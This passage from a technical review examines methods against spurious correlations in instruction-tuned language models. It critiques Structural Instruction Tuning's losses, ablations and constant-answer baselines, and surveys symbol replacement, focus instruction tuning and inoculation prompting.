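Task 1 still needs two features, and the other tasks don't use factor 1, so nothing changes for them. The mixed factor fits just as well and is just as sparse. So when the task matrix is unknown, distinct columns are not enough for this approach to recover the hidden factors.

In experiments with images of simple shapes, Lachapelle and colleagues recovered the factors well even when these were strongly correlated, while a method that assumes independent factors did much worse. They built the tasks from known factors, so they could measure how well each setting recovered them. They note that accuracy on new data can't measure this, since mixed and unmixed features can predict equally well. A researcher working with real instructions couldn't rely on accuracy either, and would have no known factors to check against.

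Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, recover a different matrix, which records which classes of data influence which concepts. Comparing two classes isolates the concepts that only one of them influences, provided the learned model has no more links between classes and concepts than the true one. If a pizza forum affected both food and sentiment, and another dataset affected only sentiment, comparing them would isolate food. When the data are not varied enough to separate every concept, such comparisons can still recover some of them. But the matrix describes the arrows from datasets to factors, not those from factors to labels. The theory also assumes continuous data and a one-to-one generating function, as Chen and colleagues' does.

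### Results for discrete text and language models

Liu and colleagues start from discrete concepts that generate both a context $x$ and the next token. They don't require a one-to-one relation, only that the context and the next token together come close to determining the concepts. Under some further conditions, they prove that a model trained to predict the next token represents the context approximately as

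$$f(x) \approx B\,\big[\log p(c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b,$$

where $c_i$ runs over all combinations of concept values and $B$ is a fixed matrix. The representation is thus a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of these combinations. Their experiments with Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models agree with the theorem.

This is much weaker than what Chen and colleagues want. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) distinguishes strong identifiability, where two models' factors agree apart from order, scale and offset, from weak identifiability, where they agree only up to multiplication by a matrix and an offset. A linear mixture is closer to the weak kind. The representation may contain both food and sentiment, but every coordinate may contain some of each, so selecting coordinates wouldn't separate them. The mixture can also lose information. For example, twenty binary concepts have over a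 million combinations, far more than the dimensions of a typical model's representation, so $B$ has no inverse.

One of the conditions also makes the theorem hard to apply to tuning on short labels. The theorem requires at least one more possible next token than the representation has dimensions, with output vectors that differ in linearly independent ways. This is reasonable in pretraining, where almost any token can come next, but a task with two one-word answers provides only one difference. The theorem can help explain why a pretrained model already represents sentiment and topic, but it doesn't show that instruction tuning separates them.

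*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) obtains a stronger result for discrete concepts by assuming that they form a hierarchy. If two models satisfy the theorem's conditions and give the same distribution of observed data, their concepts are the same except for the names of each concept's states. The proof starts with the observed variables, identifies which of them depend on the same hidden concept, merges configurations that lead to the same predictions, and repeats these steps at the next level up. The theorem suits text better than a theory of continuous factors, but it applies only if the text has the assumed hierarchy. It covers recovering the concepts behind a text, and finding which of them determine a particular task's label would take a further step.

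## Structural Instruction Tuning and what its results show

Chen and colleagues based a training method, Structural Instruction Tuning (SIT), on their theorem about recovering latent factors. SIT adds latent factors to a pretrained model and uses the instruction to select which of them may influence the answer. For sentiment analysis, the model would ideally keep a sentiment factor and drop a food factor, so that a mention of pizza no longer affects its prediction.

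SIT scored higher than ordinary instruction tuning on 18 of 21 datasets and tied on the other three. But on at least seven of the 21, the ordinary model seems to have given the same answer to every example, and none of the tests measured whether either model relied on a shortcut.

### From the instruction to the answer

SIT starts from BART-large, a pretrained model with about 400 million parameters. It has an encoder, which turns the input into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the output. SIT processes a film review in five steps:

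1. **Encoding.** The encoder reads the instruction, a few trainable vectors and the review. SIT takes the encoder's output at the start marker, a vector of 1,024 numbers, as its summary of the input.
2. **Factors.** A linear map turns this summary into $n$ latent factors. Chen and colleagues tried values of $n$ from 4 to 16.
3. **Mask.** Using only the instruction and the trainable vectors, SIT chooses a 0 or a 1 for each factor and multiplies the factor by it.
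4. **Reconstruction.** SIT combines all the factors, including those the mask removes, into one vector. This vector guides a decoder that tries to write out the original review. SIT needs this decoder only in training.
5. **Prediction.** SIT combines the factors that the mask keeps into another vector, which guides a second decoder that writes the answer.

To choose the mask, SIT averages the embeddings of the instruction's words, combines the average with the trainable vectors and computes a score for each factor. It multiplies each score by a constant between 50 and 200, converts the result into the probability of a 1, and draws a 0 or a 1. With a constant of 100, a score of 0.05 gives a 99.3% chance of a 1 and a score of −0.05 gives a 0.7% chance, so the draw rarely varies.

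Averaging the words of an instruction discards their order. The entailment instruction is to decide whether the first sentence "can infer" the following one, and swapping "first" and "following" would leave the average unchanged. The encoder receives the words in order, so the model could still distinguish the two versions, but the average provides no basis for selecting different factors for them.

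Every review with the same instruction also gets the same mask. That mask can keep food from affecting the answer only if the encoder has put food and sentiment into different factors.

### What can get past the mask

Even a perfect mask would be of little use if the answer decoder could get information from the review without going through the mask. BART's decoder normally can, because cross-attention gives the decoder access to the encoder's output for every word of the input. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they removed cross-attention.

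The size of the model suggests that SIT kept cross-attention. The reconstruction decoder has a reported 254 million parameters, the same as BART-large's standard decoder with cross-attention and its own word embeddings. Without cross-attention, it would have about 204 million. SIT also does well at reading comprehension, which often requires copying a name or a date from a passage, and that would be hard if the whole passage had to fit into one vector. If the answer decoder does have cross-attention, it can attend to every mention of pizza, whatever the mask removes. The reconstruction decoder could likewise copy the review from the encoder's output, so the factors wouldn't need to contain all of it.

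The factors may also overlap. The part of the model that creates, selects and combines them has 30 million parameters. Even if there are 16 factors and half of these parameters belong to the network that processes the trainable vectors, each factor would need about 300 dimensions to account for the other half. Together, the factors would hold nearly 5,000 numbers computed from the same 1,024, so several factors could easily contain the same information. The theorem would also require over 300 datasets for factors of this size, and the training mixture has nine.

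### The four losses

SIT minimises the sum

$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{pre}} + \lambda_{\text{uic}}L_{\text{uic}} + \lambda_{\text{dis}}L_{\text{dis}}.$$

The reconstruction loss $L_{\text{rec}}$ is low when the first decoder gives the original text a high probability, and the prediction loss $L_{\text{pre}}$ is low when the second decoder gives the correct answer a high probability. The other two terms are penalties on the theorem's task matrix $A$, which SIT builds from the masks of the training tasks. The matrix has an entry $a_{ki}$ for each task $k$ and factor $i$.

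The identifiability loss $L_{\text{uic}}$ comes from the theorem's condition that no two columns of $A$ are equal. A yes-or-no condition gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so Chen and colleagues replace it with a high power:

$$L_{\text{uic}} = \sum_{i,j}\Big[\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big(a_{ki}a_{kj} + (1-a_{ki})(1-a_{kj})\big) - \delta_{ij}\Big]^{\alpha}.$$

The inner sum counts the tasks that use both factors or neither, and $\delta_{ij}$ cancels the comparison of a factor with itself. With five tasks and $\alpha = 50$, the value they recommend, two factors add the following to the loss each time the sum compares them:

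| Tasks on which the two columns match | Penalty |
| --- | --- |
| 5 of 5 | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | $0.8^{50} \approx 0.000014$ |
| 3 of 5 | $0.6^{50} \approx 0.000000000008$ |

One identical pair of factors would add as much to the penalty as about 70,000 pairs that match on four tasks, and 16 factors form only 120 pairs. The penalty therefore follows the theorem, but it has almost no effect on whether two columns differ on more than one task, or on whether the model chooses the right factors for each task.

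The task distinction loss $L_{\text{dis}}$ does the same for the rows of the matrix, penalising two tasks that use the same set of factors. Neither penalty stops a task from using every factor. Suppose there are 16 factors and sentiment analysis uses them all. The other four tasks have $2^4 = 16$ possible subsets, so each factor can be used by a different subset, which makes all the columns differ. Each of these four tasks then uses eight factors, and any two of the five tasks agree on exactly half of the factors. The identifiability loss is about 0.0009 and the task distinction loss is practically zero, although the mask for sentiment removes nothing.

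None of the four losses keeps a shortcut out of a factor the task uses, either. Suppose the encoder puts praise and pizza into the same factor, and pizza helps predict the label in training. The prediction loss falls because the factor is more informative. The reconstruction loss doesn't rise, since the review is just as easy to recover, and the two penalties don't change, because they depend only on the masks. SIT training therefore rewards the shortcut, as ordinary instruction tuning does. Lachapelle and colleagues' approach at least encourages each task to use no more features than it needs, but SIT has no term that does this.

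### The experiment

Chen and colleagues trained on XSum and CNN/DailyMail for summarisation, two versions of DuoRC for reading comprehension, AG News and TREC for topic classification, and IMDB and Yelp for sentiment analysis. For paraphrase detection, they used the Wikipedia part of PAWS (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), a dataset of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words. They trained for ten epochs, using at most 15,000 examples from each dataset per epoch.

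They compared SIT with two other versions of BART-large. One was trained on the same mixture without instructions. The other, the ordinary instruction-tuned model, had the same trainable vectors and instructions (one per task) as SIT but no factors, mask or reconstruction.

Chen and colleagues tested SIT on twelve held-out datasets. Six belonged to the training tasks, and the other six tested entailment and linguistic acceptability (whether a sentence is acceptable English). Nine of the twelve come from *GLUE* (2018), a language understanding benchmark that keeps most of its test labels private, so Chen and colleagues used its development sets. They separated training and held-out tasks less strictly than Wei and colleagues did in their work on FLAN, which removed paraphrase detection from training before testing entailment. Chen and colleagues trained SIT on PAWS, a paraphrase detection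 dataset, and then tested it on entailment with an instruction that is also about two sentences and begins with the same words.

### The gains in points

These are the scores on the test sets of the nine training datasets. Summarisation and reading comprehension are scored by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, and the other tasks by accuracy.

| Dataset | No instructions | Ordinary instruction tuning | SIT | SIT's gain over ordinary tuning |
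| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XSum | 31.41 | 30.92 | 33.59 | 2.67 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 26.01 | 36.67 | 38.33 | 1.66 |
| DuoRC, first version | 34.92 | 54.81 | 63.27 | 8.46 |
| DuoRC, second version | 23.92 | 31.94 | 38.30 | 6.36 |
| AG News | 87.78 | 90.67 | 91.75 | 1.08 |
| TREC | 80.8 | 65.0 | 85.4 | 20.4 |
| PAWS | 42.88 | 55.79 | 76.75 | 20.96 |
| IMDB | 90.57 | 95.17 | 96.11 | 0.94 |
| Yelp | 67.28 | 70.32 | 78.44 | 8.12 |

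The two largest gains are on datasets where the ordinary model did unexpectedly badly. On TREC, it was almost 16 points behind the model without instructions, although both had trained on TREC. On PAWS, Zhang and colleagues trained BERT-base, a much smaller model, on the same 49,401 pairs, and it reached 90.4%, almost 14 points above SIT. Chen and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model had too few paraphrase examples, but the BERT-base result means something else must have gone wrong in its training, and the same problem may have affected SIT.

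For the held-out datasets, Chen and colleagues mostly emphasise relative improvements, which look large when the baseline is low. Their 60.51% improvement on Gigaword, a dataset of very short news summaries, is a rise in ROUGE-L from 12.51 to 20.08, or 7.57 points. The 31.30% improvement on the entailment dataset RTE is a rise in accuracy from 47.29% to 62.09%, or 14.8 points. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, the score rose from 61.87 to 70.29, or 8.42 points.

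Summary length could explain part of the gain on Gigaword. According to *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023), reference summaries average 52 characters in Gigaword's test set, compared with 125 in XSum's training set and 295 in CNN/DailyMail's. A model that wrote shorter summaries could score higher without choosing their content any better. Chen and colleagues don't report the lengths of their models' outputs.

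### A baseline that almost always answered "no"

On RTE, the ordinary model scored 47.29%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. This corresponds to 131 correct answers on the 277 pairs in the development set. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* reports that the two labels make up 52.7% and 47.3% of that set. The less common label is "not entailed", so a model that always gave this answer would get exactly the same score as the ordinary model.

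The same thing happens on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset of news sentences, where 129 of the 408 pairs, or 31.62%, are not paraphrases. It happens again on QQP, which consists of pairs of questions from the website Quora. In PAWS, 44.2% of the Wikipedia pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "no" would score about 55.8%. The table compares the models with constant answers on these datasets and on three more entailment datasets, QNLI, MNLI and WNLI:

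| Dataset | Examples | Always "no" | Always the most common answer | Ordinary instruction tuning | SIT | SIT's margin over the most common answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAWS | 8,000 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.79 | 76.75 | 21.0 |
| MRPC | 408 | 31.6 | 68.4 | 31.62 | 70.1 | 1.7 |
| QQP | 40,430 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.19 | 68.24 | 5.0 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.52 | 55.96 | 5.5 |
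| RTE | 277 | 47.3 | 52.7 | 47.29 | 62.09 | 9.4 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,815 | 31.8 (neutral) | 35.5 | 31.82 | 39.62 | 4.1 |
| WNLI | 71 | 56.3 | 56.3 | 56.34 | 56.34 | 0 |

MNLI has three labels, and the ordinary model's score matches the share of examples labeled "neutral", meaning that the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. For WNLI, the figure for always giving the same answer is an inference. The score of 56.34% equals 40 of 71, and a BERT model without pretraining has the same accuracy to four decimal places on its Hugging Face page, *add_BERT_no_pretrain_wnli*. Researchers often leave WNLI out because, as *Tackling Multiple Tasks with One Single Learning Framework* (2022) notes, models had not beaten always choosing the most common label.

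Seven scores are so close to what a model would get by always giving the same answer that coincidence is very unlikely, though only the individual predictions could confirm that the model did this. Answering "no" to every question about two sentences would explain six of the scores, and "neutral" is the closest label to "no" in the seventh. The model could have learned to do this from PAWS, the only training dataset with such questions, where "no" is the more common answer.

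The ordinary model probably has a single failure, on questions about pairs of sentences, that is counted seven times in the results. On the six held-out datasets in the table, SIT's average advantage is 11.9 points over the ordinary model but 4.3 points over always giving the most common answer. On MRPC, the advantage shrinks from 38.5 points to 1.7, since SIT gets 286 answers right and the most common answer would get 279.

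Always giving the most common answer is a demanding baseline, since a model that has never seen a dataset has no information about which answer is most common in it. SIT's advantage on QQP, QNLI and MNLI, which have thousands of examples, is also too large to be explained by chance. On RTE, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way, so SIT's 9.4-point advantage is probably real too, but the difference on MRPC is well within the margin. SIT had therefore learned something about comparing sentences that the ordinary model hadn't.

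A model could beat a constant answer by relying on word overlap, answering "yes" when two sentences share many words and "no" otherwise, without understanding either sentence. PAWS is better evidence because nearly all its pairs share most of their words. A model that Zhang and colleagues trained on single words and pairs of neighbouring words scored only 55.8% there, so SIT must have been using more of the sentences' structure to reach 76.75%.

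### New answers, and training on a few examples

SIT did no better than ordinary instruction tuning when the answers were new. On DBPedia, where the task is to sort descriptions into categories such as "Company", both models scored 0.50%. On CoLA, which tests linguistic acceptability, both scored 0.00%. A model that always picked the same allowed answer would have scored higher on either dataset, so both models were failing to give an allowed answer.

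Chen and colleagues looked at some of the DBPedia answers and found that the models often gave a similar category from training, such as "Business" instead of "Company", even though the instruction lists the allowed categories. This is a label-space shortcut, and SIT had it as much as the ordinary model did. Constrained decoding, which permits only the listed categories, would have shown whether the models could sort the texts correctly.

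Chen and colleagues then trained both models further on 1,024 examples from each held-out dataset. On DBPedia, SIT reached 93.16% and the ordinary model 76.33%. A model that always gave the same answer would score far below both, so this is good evidence that SIT learned the new categories faster.

The paper's highlighted result for CoLA is much weaker. SIT reached 69.03%, compared with 38.16% for the ordinary model. But 69.1% of the sentences in the development set are acceptable, so SIT got one fewer right than a model that labels every sentence acceptable. *GLUE* evaluates CoLA with the Matthews correlation, which is zero for any constant answer and would have exposed the problem.

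Further training sometimes made SIT worse. On the mismatched part of MNLI, whose texts come from different sources than MNLI's training data, SIT's accuracy fell from 39.89% to 35.21%. On WNLI, the accuracy of both models fell from 56.34% to 43.66%. These two figures add up to 100%, as they would if the models had switched from always giving one answer to always giving the other. Chen and colleagues suspect that the learning rate was too high for tasks the models could already do.

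### What the ablations leave open

An ablation removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. Chen and colleagues removed each of the two penalties in turn and tested the resulting models on held-out datasets:

| Dataset | SIT | Without the identifiability loss | Without the task distinction loss | Ordinary instruction tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gigaword | 20.08 | 19.57 | 19.14 | 12.51 |
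| SQuAD | 70.29 | 69.59 | 69.04 | 61.87 |
| MRPC | 70.1 | 31.62 | 31.62 | 31.62 |
| QQP | 68.24 | 63.18 | 63.19 | 63.19 |
| QNLI | 55.96 | 44.28 | 50.45 | 50.52 |
| RTE | 62.09 | 52.35 | 47.29 | 47.29 |
| MNLI (matched) | 39.62 | 35.28 | 31.82 | 31.82 |
| WNLI | 56.34 | 54.93 | 43.66 | 56.34 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that both penalties help the model generalise. On Gigaword and SQuAD, where a constant answer isn't an issue, the penalties made little difference. Removing either one lowered the score by 0.5 to 1.3 points, while SIT's whole advantage was about 8 points. On the sentiment dataset SST-2, removing one or the other lowered SIT's score from 93.23% to 92.89% or 91.74%. Most of the gain on Gigaword and SQuAD must therefore come from other parts of SIT, such as the reconstruction loss or the extra parameters. The paper doesn't report results for SIT without the reconstruction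 loss, without the mask, or with both penalties removed at once.

On the paraphrase datasets, the model's success seems to depend entirely on the penalties. Without either one, it again scored the same as if it had always answered "no". The penalties may prevent this collapse, but it is unclear how. They only require the columns and rows of the task matrix to differ, and a model with two identical columns could still learn to compare sentences.

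Whether a training run collapses may instead be partly luck. Every score comes from a single reported run, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a penalty from that of a random seed. SIT also had more settings to tune than the ordinary model, because Chen and colleagues selected the number of factors and the weights of the two penalties. Suppose each run had a 50% chance of collapsing, whatever its settings. Ten runs with different settings would all collapse only about once in a thousand times, so picking the best setting would make SIT look stable even if it were no more stable than the ordinary model.

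Running each version with five different seeds, and trying the same number of settings for each, would show whether the penalties prevent the collapse. A fair baseline also needs the same capacity as SIT, which has 30 million more parameters than the ordinary model when answering and another 254 million in training. The most informative comparison would keep these parameters and the reconstruction loss but set every entry of the mask to 1. Any remaining advantage for SIT would then have to come from selecting factors.

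### What would show that SIT removes a shortcut

Chen and colleagues designed SIT to deal with spurious correlations, but they didn't create or measure one in any of their datasets. They take higher scores on new datasets as evidence that SIT captures stable causal relationships. However, the ordinary model's low scores seem to come largely from answering "no" regardless of the text, rather than from relying on a topic such as pizza. A model that learned to use the text would score higher even if it still relied on a topic shortcut.

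Even a correct answer on a hard example can come from a shortcut. *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference* (2018) tested entailment models on pairs in which the second sentence consists of consecutive words from the first but doesn't follow from it. For example, hearing that the tapes are of no importance doesn't imply hearing the tapes. The models got some of these pairs right, but mostly where the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked. Removing the negation words reduced accuracy to nearly zero, which showed that the models had relied on them and that the original score overstated the models' ability.

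The PAWS paper includes the kind of test SIT needs. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on QQP, where sentences with the same words are usually paraphrases, and it scored 90.5% on QQP's test set. On a set of similar questions with their words rearranged, it scored 33.5%. Only 31.3% of these pairs are paraphrases, so BERT did little better than if it had always answered "yes", which is what a model that relies on shared words would do. After they added 11,988 rearranged pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy on such pairs rose to 85.0% and its accuracy on QQP stayed at 90.5%. A model that used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words improved by one point, to 30.0%, so BERT's improvement can't have come from learning only that "no" is the more common answer.

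SIT's training data already contained rearranged pairs, so its score on PAWS doesn't show whether it can avoid relying on a correlation in its training data. One could test this by training SIT and the ordinary model on QQP without any PAWS pairs, then testing both on PAWS. To test a topic shortcut, one could add the filtered restaurant reviews to the training mixture, test both models on aligned and reversed reviews, and compare them with a control model trained without the correlation. If SIT works as intended, its scores on the aligned and reversed reviews should be much closer together than the ordinary model's, without a loss of accuracy on reviews in general.

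SIT's design also allows more direct tests. If the choice of factors matters, using the summarisation mask on a sentiment question should make the answers worse. Rewriting a review to be about pizza, without changing its opinion, should change the factors that the sentiment mask removes but hardly change those it keeps. Chen and colleagues report neither test, and they don't show which factors each task ended up using or what those factors contain.

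Nobody else seems to have run these tests either. Chen and colleagues posted their preprint in February 2024 and promised to release the code when the paper was published. As of December 2026, there appears to be no peer-reviewed version, public code or independent replication. Chen and colleagues named large language models as a direction for future work, but no one appears to have published a version of SIT for a model larger than BART-large.

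## Breaking the correlation in the training data or the prompt

Structural Instruction Tuning leaves the training examples as they are and relies on the model to separate the causal factors from the rest. Researchers can also change the examples or the prompts, so that training rewards the shortcut less or ties it to a particular instruction. These changes don't require a special architecture, but someone usually has to know in advance which cue is irrelevant. Most of the experiments below use models with at least 3 billion parameters.

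| Method | Change in training | Change at test | Kind of test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causality-aware post-training | Random letters replace the events in a problem | The same | Shifted: swapped or made-up events |
| Focus instruction tuning | Instructions name a feature to use or ignore | The user names a feature | Reversed, but the synthetic training data had no correlation |
| Inoculation prompting | The prompt describes the shortcut | None | Reversed |
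| Consistency training | The model learns to agree with itself | None | Reversed |
| Counterfactual examples | Added examples go against the correlation | None | Reversed in some experiments |

### Replacing events with random letters

Gui and Ji call their replacement of event names with random letters causality-aware post-training. The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini, with two or three worked examples in its prompt, lists the events in a problem and describes what it means for each one to occur or not.
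2. It rewrites the problem with a numbered symbol for each event. In training, it rewrites the solution too. A program checks the result and repeats the step if any of the listed events remain.
3. The program assigns a random capital letter to each symbol.
4. A smaller model trains on the rewritten problems and solutions. At test time, new problems go through the same rewriting before the smaller model receives them.

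The alarm problem, shortened here, changes as follows (the letters are an example):

| Stage | Problem |
| --- | --- |
| Original | The alarm rings with probability 51% if the husband sets it and 42% if he doesn't. Does setting it make ringing more likely? |
| Symbols | Symbol 3 = 1 has probability 51% if symbol 1 = 1 and 42% if symbol 1 = 0. Does symbol 1 = 1 make symbol 3 = 1 more likely? |
| Letters | T = 1 has probability 51% if K = 1 and 42% if K = 0. Does K = 1 make T = 1 more likely? |

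The answer is yes at every stage, but in the last one the model can't use anything it knows about alarms. (Symbol 2 is the wife, who also affects the alarm in the full problem.)

Gui and Ji fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on two benchmarks of yes-or-no problems. PrOntoQA requires chains of deductions from facts such as "every cat is a feline", and CLadder asks about causes and effects. Training used only problems that agree with common sense. Besides more of these, the tests included problems with swapped events, which make unlikely claims, and problems with nonsense words for events. The table gives accuracy in percent:

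| | PrOntoQA: common sense | Swapped | Nonsense | CLadder: common sense | Swapped | Nonsense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, reasoning | 86.50 | 80.25 | 80.50 | 70.00 | 71.15 | 72.36 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning and worked examples | 86.50 | 73.50 | 80.00 | 72.88 | 71.15 | 74.41 |
| **Qwen, 100 training examples** | | | | | | |
| Ordinary, answers only | 99.75 | 61.50 | 71.25 | 67.60 | 60.10 | 55.57 |
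| Letters, answers only | 89.00 | 83.75 | 88.75 | 67.21 | 64.42 | 63.57 |
| Ordinary, with reasoning | 99.50 | 70.75 | 79.00 | 67.98 | 68.85 | 62.70 |
| Letters, with reasoning | 87.50 | 82.50 | 81.00 | 75.96 | 77.98 | 69.43 |
| **Qwen, 90% of the data** | | | | | | |
| Ordinary, with reasoning | 100.00 | 74.00 | 83.75 | 95.38 | 95.67 | 88.09 |
| Letters, with reasoning | 99.50 | 93.00 | 96.75 | 93.08 | 94.62 | 88.57 |

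The PrOntoQA results are good evidence that the method reduces reliance on a shortcut. With 100 answer-only examples, ordinary fine-tuning produced a 38-point gap between commonsense and swapped problems, and using letters reduced it to 5. More data didn't help the ordinary model, which scored 58% on swapped problems after training on answers to 90% of the data. It could get every training problem right from general knowledge, so training didn't require it to learn the deductions.

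The letters did not remove the gap completely. Even with 90% of the data, the smaller model did 6.5 points worse on swapped problems than on commonsense ones. If the letters hid everything about the events, all three test sets would look alike to the model, unless the sets differ in logical structure. GPT-4o-mini may make more mistakes when it rewrites unusual problems, which could explain the remaining gap. The rewriting is hard to get right. Even a worked example that people had corrected by hand uses the symbol for "real number" where the original has the adjective "real", though this doesn't change the answer.

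Gui and Ji describe the loss on commonsense problems as consistently within 3%. This holds with 90% of the data, but with 100 examples the loss on PrOntoQA was 11 to 12 points. Some loss is expected because the letters hide general knowledge that helps with commonsense problems. The loss nearly disappeared with more data, so mistakes in the rewriting probably explain little of it.

On CLadder, ordinary fine-tuning with reasoning did no worse on swapped problems than on commonsense ones, so there was no sign of a commonsense shortcut to remove. Letters still raised all three scores by 7 to 9 points with 100 examples, but this advantage largely disappeared with 90% of the data. The letters seem to have helped by making the problems easier to learn from a few examples.

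The smaller model trained with letters and reasoning also beat GPT-4o on five of the six test sets, though by only a point or two on PrOntoQA. GPT-4o-mini helped the smaller model with every problem, and GPT-4o was not fine-tuned. A fairer comparison would give GPT-4o the rewritten problems too. Changing the names can help even without training. When GPT-4o-mini answered PrOntoQA problems directly, it scored 83.5% on commonsense problems, 61.25% on swapped ones and 78% on nonsense ones.

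The letters have to be assigned at random. When Gui and Ji assigned them in alphabetical order, the model learned faster at first but ended up significantly worse. Their worked examples suggest that alphabetical letters give the model a new shortcut by revealing the proof. In two of the three examples for PrOntoQA, the symbols follow the order of the proof (tabby, cat, feline, carnivore, mammal, furry), although the facts appear in a different order.

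The method depends on knowing that the names are irrelevant. Lin and colleagues proved that this kind of extra information is necessary for telling causal features from spurious ones. The names are irrelevant in formal logic, but not in a task such as sentiment analysis.

*Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023) introduced an earlier method, symbol tuning, which replaces the answers but leaves the input unchanged. The prompt contains labelled examples but no instruction, and arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar" replace "positive" and "negative". The model can't guess the task from the label names, so it has to work it out from the examples. This targets the label-space shortcut, but if every positive example mentions pizza, a model can still learn to answer "foo" whenever it sees the word "pizza".

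### Naming the feature to use or ignore

Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, kept both the content and the answer words but added instructions about which features to use. In their focus instruction tuning, the target depends on the instruction:

$$y_{\text{focus}} = \begin{cases} y & \text{if it says to use the real task feature, to ignore the cue, or nothing,} \\ y_s & \text{if it says to use the cue.} \end{cases}$$

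Here $y$ is the correct label and $y_s$ is the label that goes with the cue's value $s$. Suppose the task is entailment, the cue is the genre of the text, and fiction goes with "contradiction". For a pair from a novel in which the premise implies the hypothesis, the target is "entailment" if the instruction is to ignore genre and "contradiction" if the instruction is to focus on it. About 5% of training examples have no such instruction.

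The researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The entailment training data covered three genres, each with an assigned label. At test, the researchers varied how often each genre appeared with its assigned label, and they included a test that reversed the pairing. The models followed the instructions with very high accuracy. On three genres absent from training, they still judged entailment correctly more than 80% of the time when told to focus on it or to ignore genre. They couldn't answer by genre on these examples because they hadn't been given labels for the new genres.

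These tests don't show that the method removes a shortcut, because Lamb and colleagues had made the cue independent of the correct label in the training data. Their sentiment experiment shows why this matters. They had a language model insert "Pineapple" or "Bayesian" into every film review without changing its sentiment, and in training each word was equally common in positive and negative reviews. The table gives average accuracy over four test sets, one of them reversed. The first number is for instructions to focus on sentiment, the second for instructions to focus on the inserted word:

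| Fine-tuning | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Vicuna 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct labels, no focus instructions | 0.950 / 0.445 | 0.954 / 0.445 | 0.956 / 0.446 |
| Focus targets, no focus instructions | 0.794 / 0.506 | 0.686 / 0.606 | 0.602 / 0.676 |
| Focus targets with focus instructions | 0.954 / 0.999 | 0.951 / 0.998 | 0.953 / 0.999 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels was just as accurate at classifying sentiment, and its accuracy hardly varied between test sets. Once the correlation was gone from the data, the focus instructions added control over the model but no robustness. The paper's main comparison, the middle row, makes the method look better than it is. That model was trained on similar reviews whose targets sometimes followed the sentiment and sometimes the inserted word, with nothing to indicate which applied.

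A third experiment used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, without removing any correlations. Lamb and colleagues trained on six kinds of social group and also tested on three others. The models followed focus instructions about as well for the new kinds as for those in training. This is more useful than control over an inserted word, because nobody has to anticipate every bias before training. But pretrained models have already learned many of the stereotypes they are told to ignore. If a model has learned a link between ambiance and positive reviews from one filtered dataset, telling it to ignore that link may be less effective. The researchers also report difficulties on HANS, where the cues overlap.

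### Describing the shortcut in the training prompt

Inoculation prompting leaves the correlation in the training data and describes it in the training prompts. In the ambiance experiment, Wichers and colleagues added a sentence such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." They left the sentence out at test time.

Of the six versions they tried, the best recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation on the reversed test. Even the worst did substantially better than ordinary training followed by a test prompt stating that scores can range from 0 to 4 regardless of category. Stating the correlation worked better than telling the model to give such reviews higher scores. Sentences about food or shoe size did much worse, so a difference between the training and test prompts can't by itself explain the gain.

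The proposed explanation is that a model has little to learn from examples that it already expects. Let $R$ be a model's reliance on the cue, for example its accuracy on aligned reviews minus its accuracy on reversed ones, and let $R^*$ be the reliance that fits the training data best. If training reaches $R^*$ under the training prompt, then

$$R_{\text{after}}(\text{plain}) - R_{\text{before}}(\text{plain}) = k\,\big[R^* - R_{\text{before}}(\text{inoculated})\big],$$

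where $k$ measures how well a change learned under one prompt carries over to the other. Suppose $R^*$ is 60 points and the untrained model relies on ambiance by 5 points under a plain prompt. Ordinary training raises this to 60. If the inoculation sentence alone already raises reliance to 50, training has to add only 10, and with $k = 1$ the model ends up at 15 under a plain prompt. A vaguer sentence that raises it only to 20 would leave the model at 45.

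This suggests that choosing a sentence takes little compute, since one can try several on the untrained model and take the one that makes it rely most on the spurious correlation. Across the sentences Wichers and colleagues tried, including unrelated ones, this reliance correlated at 0.90 with later accuracy on the reversed test. The explanation also fits Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' assumption that surprising text produces large gradients.

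The same equation predicts that if the sentence also brings out something the model should learn, training will teach less of that too. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on responses with two traits. When the responses were playful and brief, asking for brevity in training removed nearly all of the brevity and kept the playfulness. But when they were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, since playful responses tend to be empathetic anyway. In the restaurant reviews, an inoculation sentence might likewise keep a model from learning how much a reviewer's opinion of the ambiance should count, and the reversed test wouldn't reveal this.

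Inoculation leaves the shortcut in the model, which learns to use it when told to. When the researchers put the sentence about ambiance back into the test prompt, the inoculated model did worse on the reversed test than a model with ordinary training, which indicates that it relied on ambiance more. Inoculation may be enough for someone who controls the prompts, but a user's own remark about ambiance could conceivably have a similar effect to that sentence.

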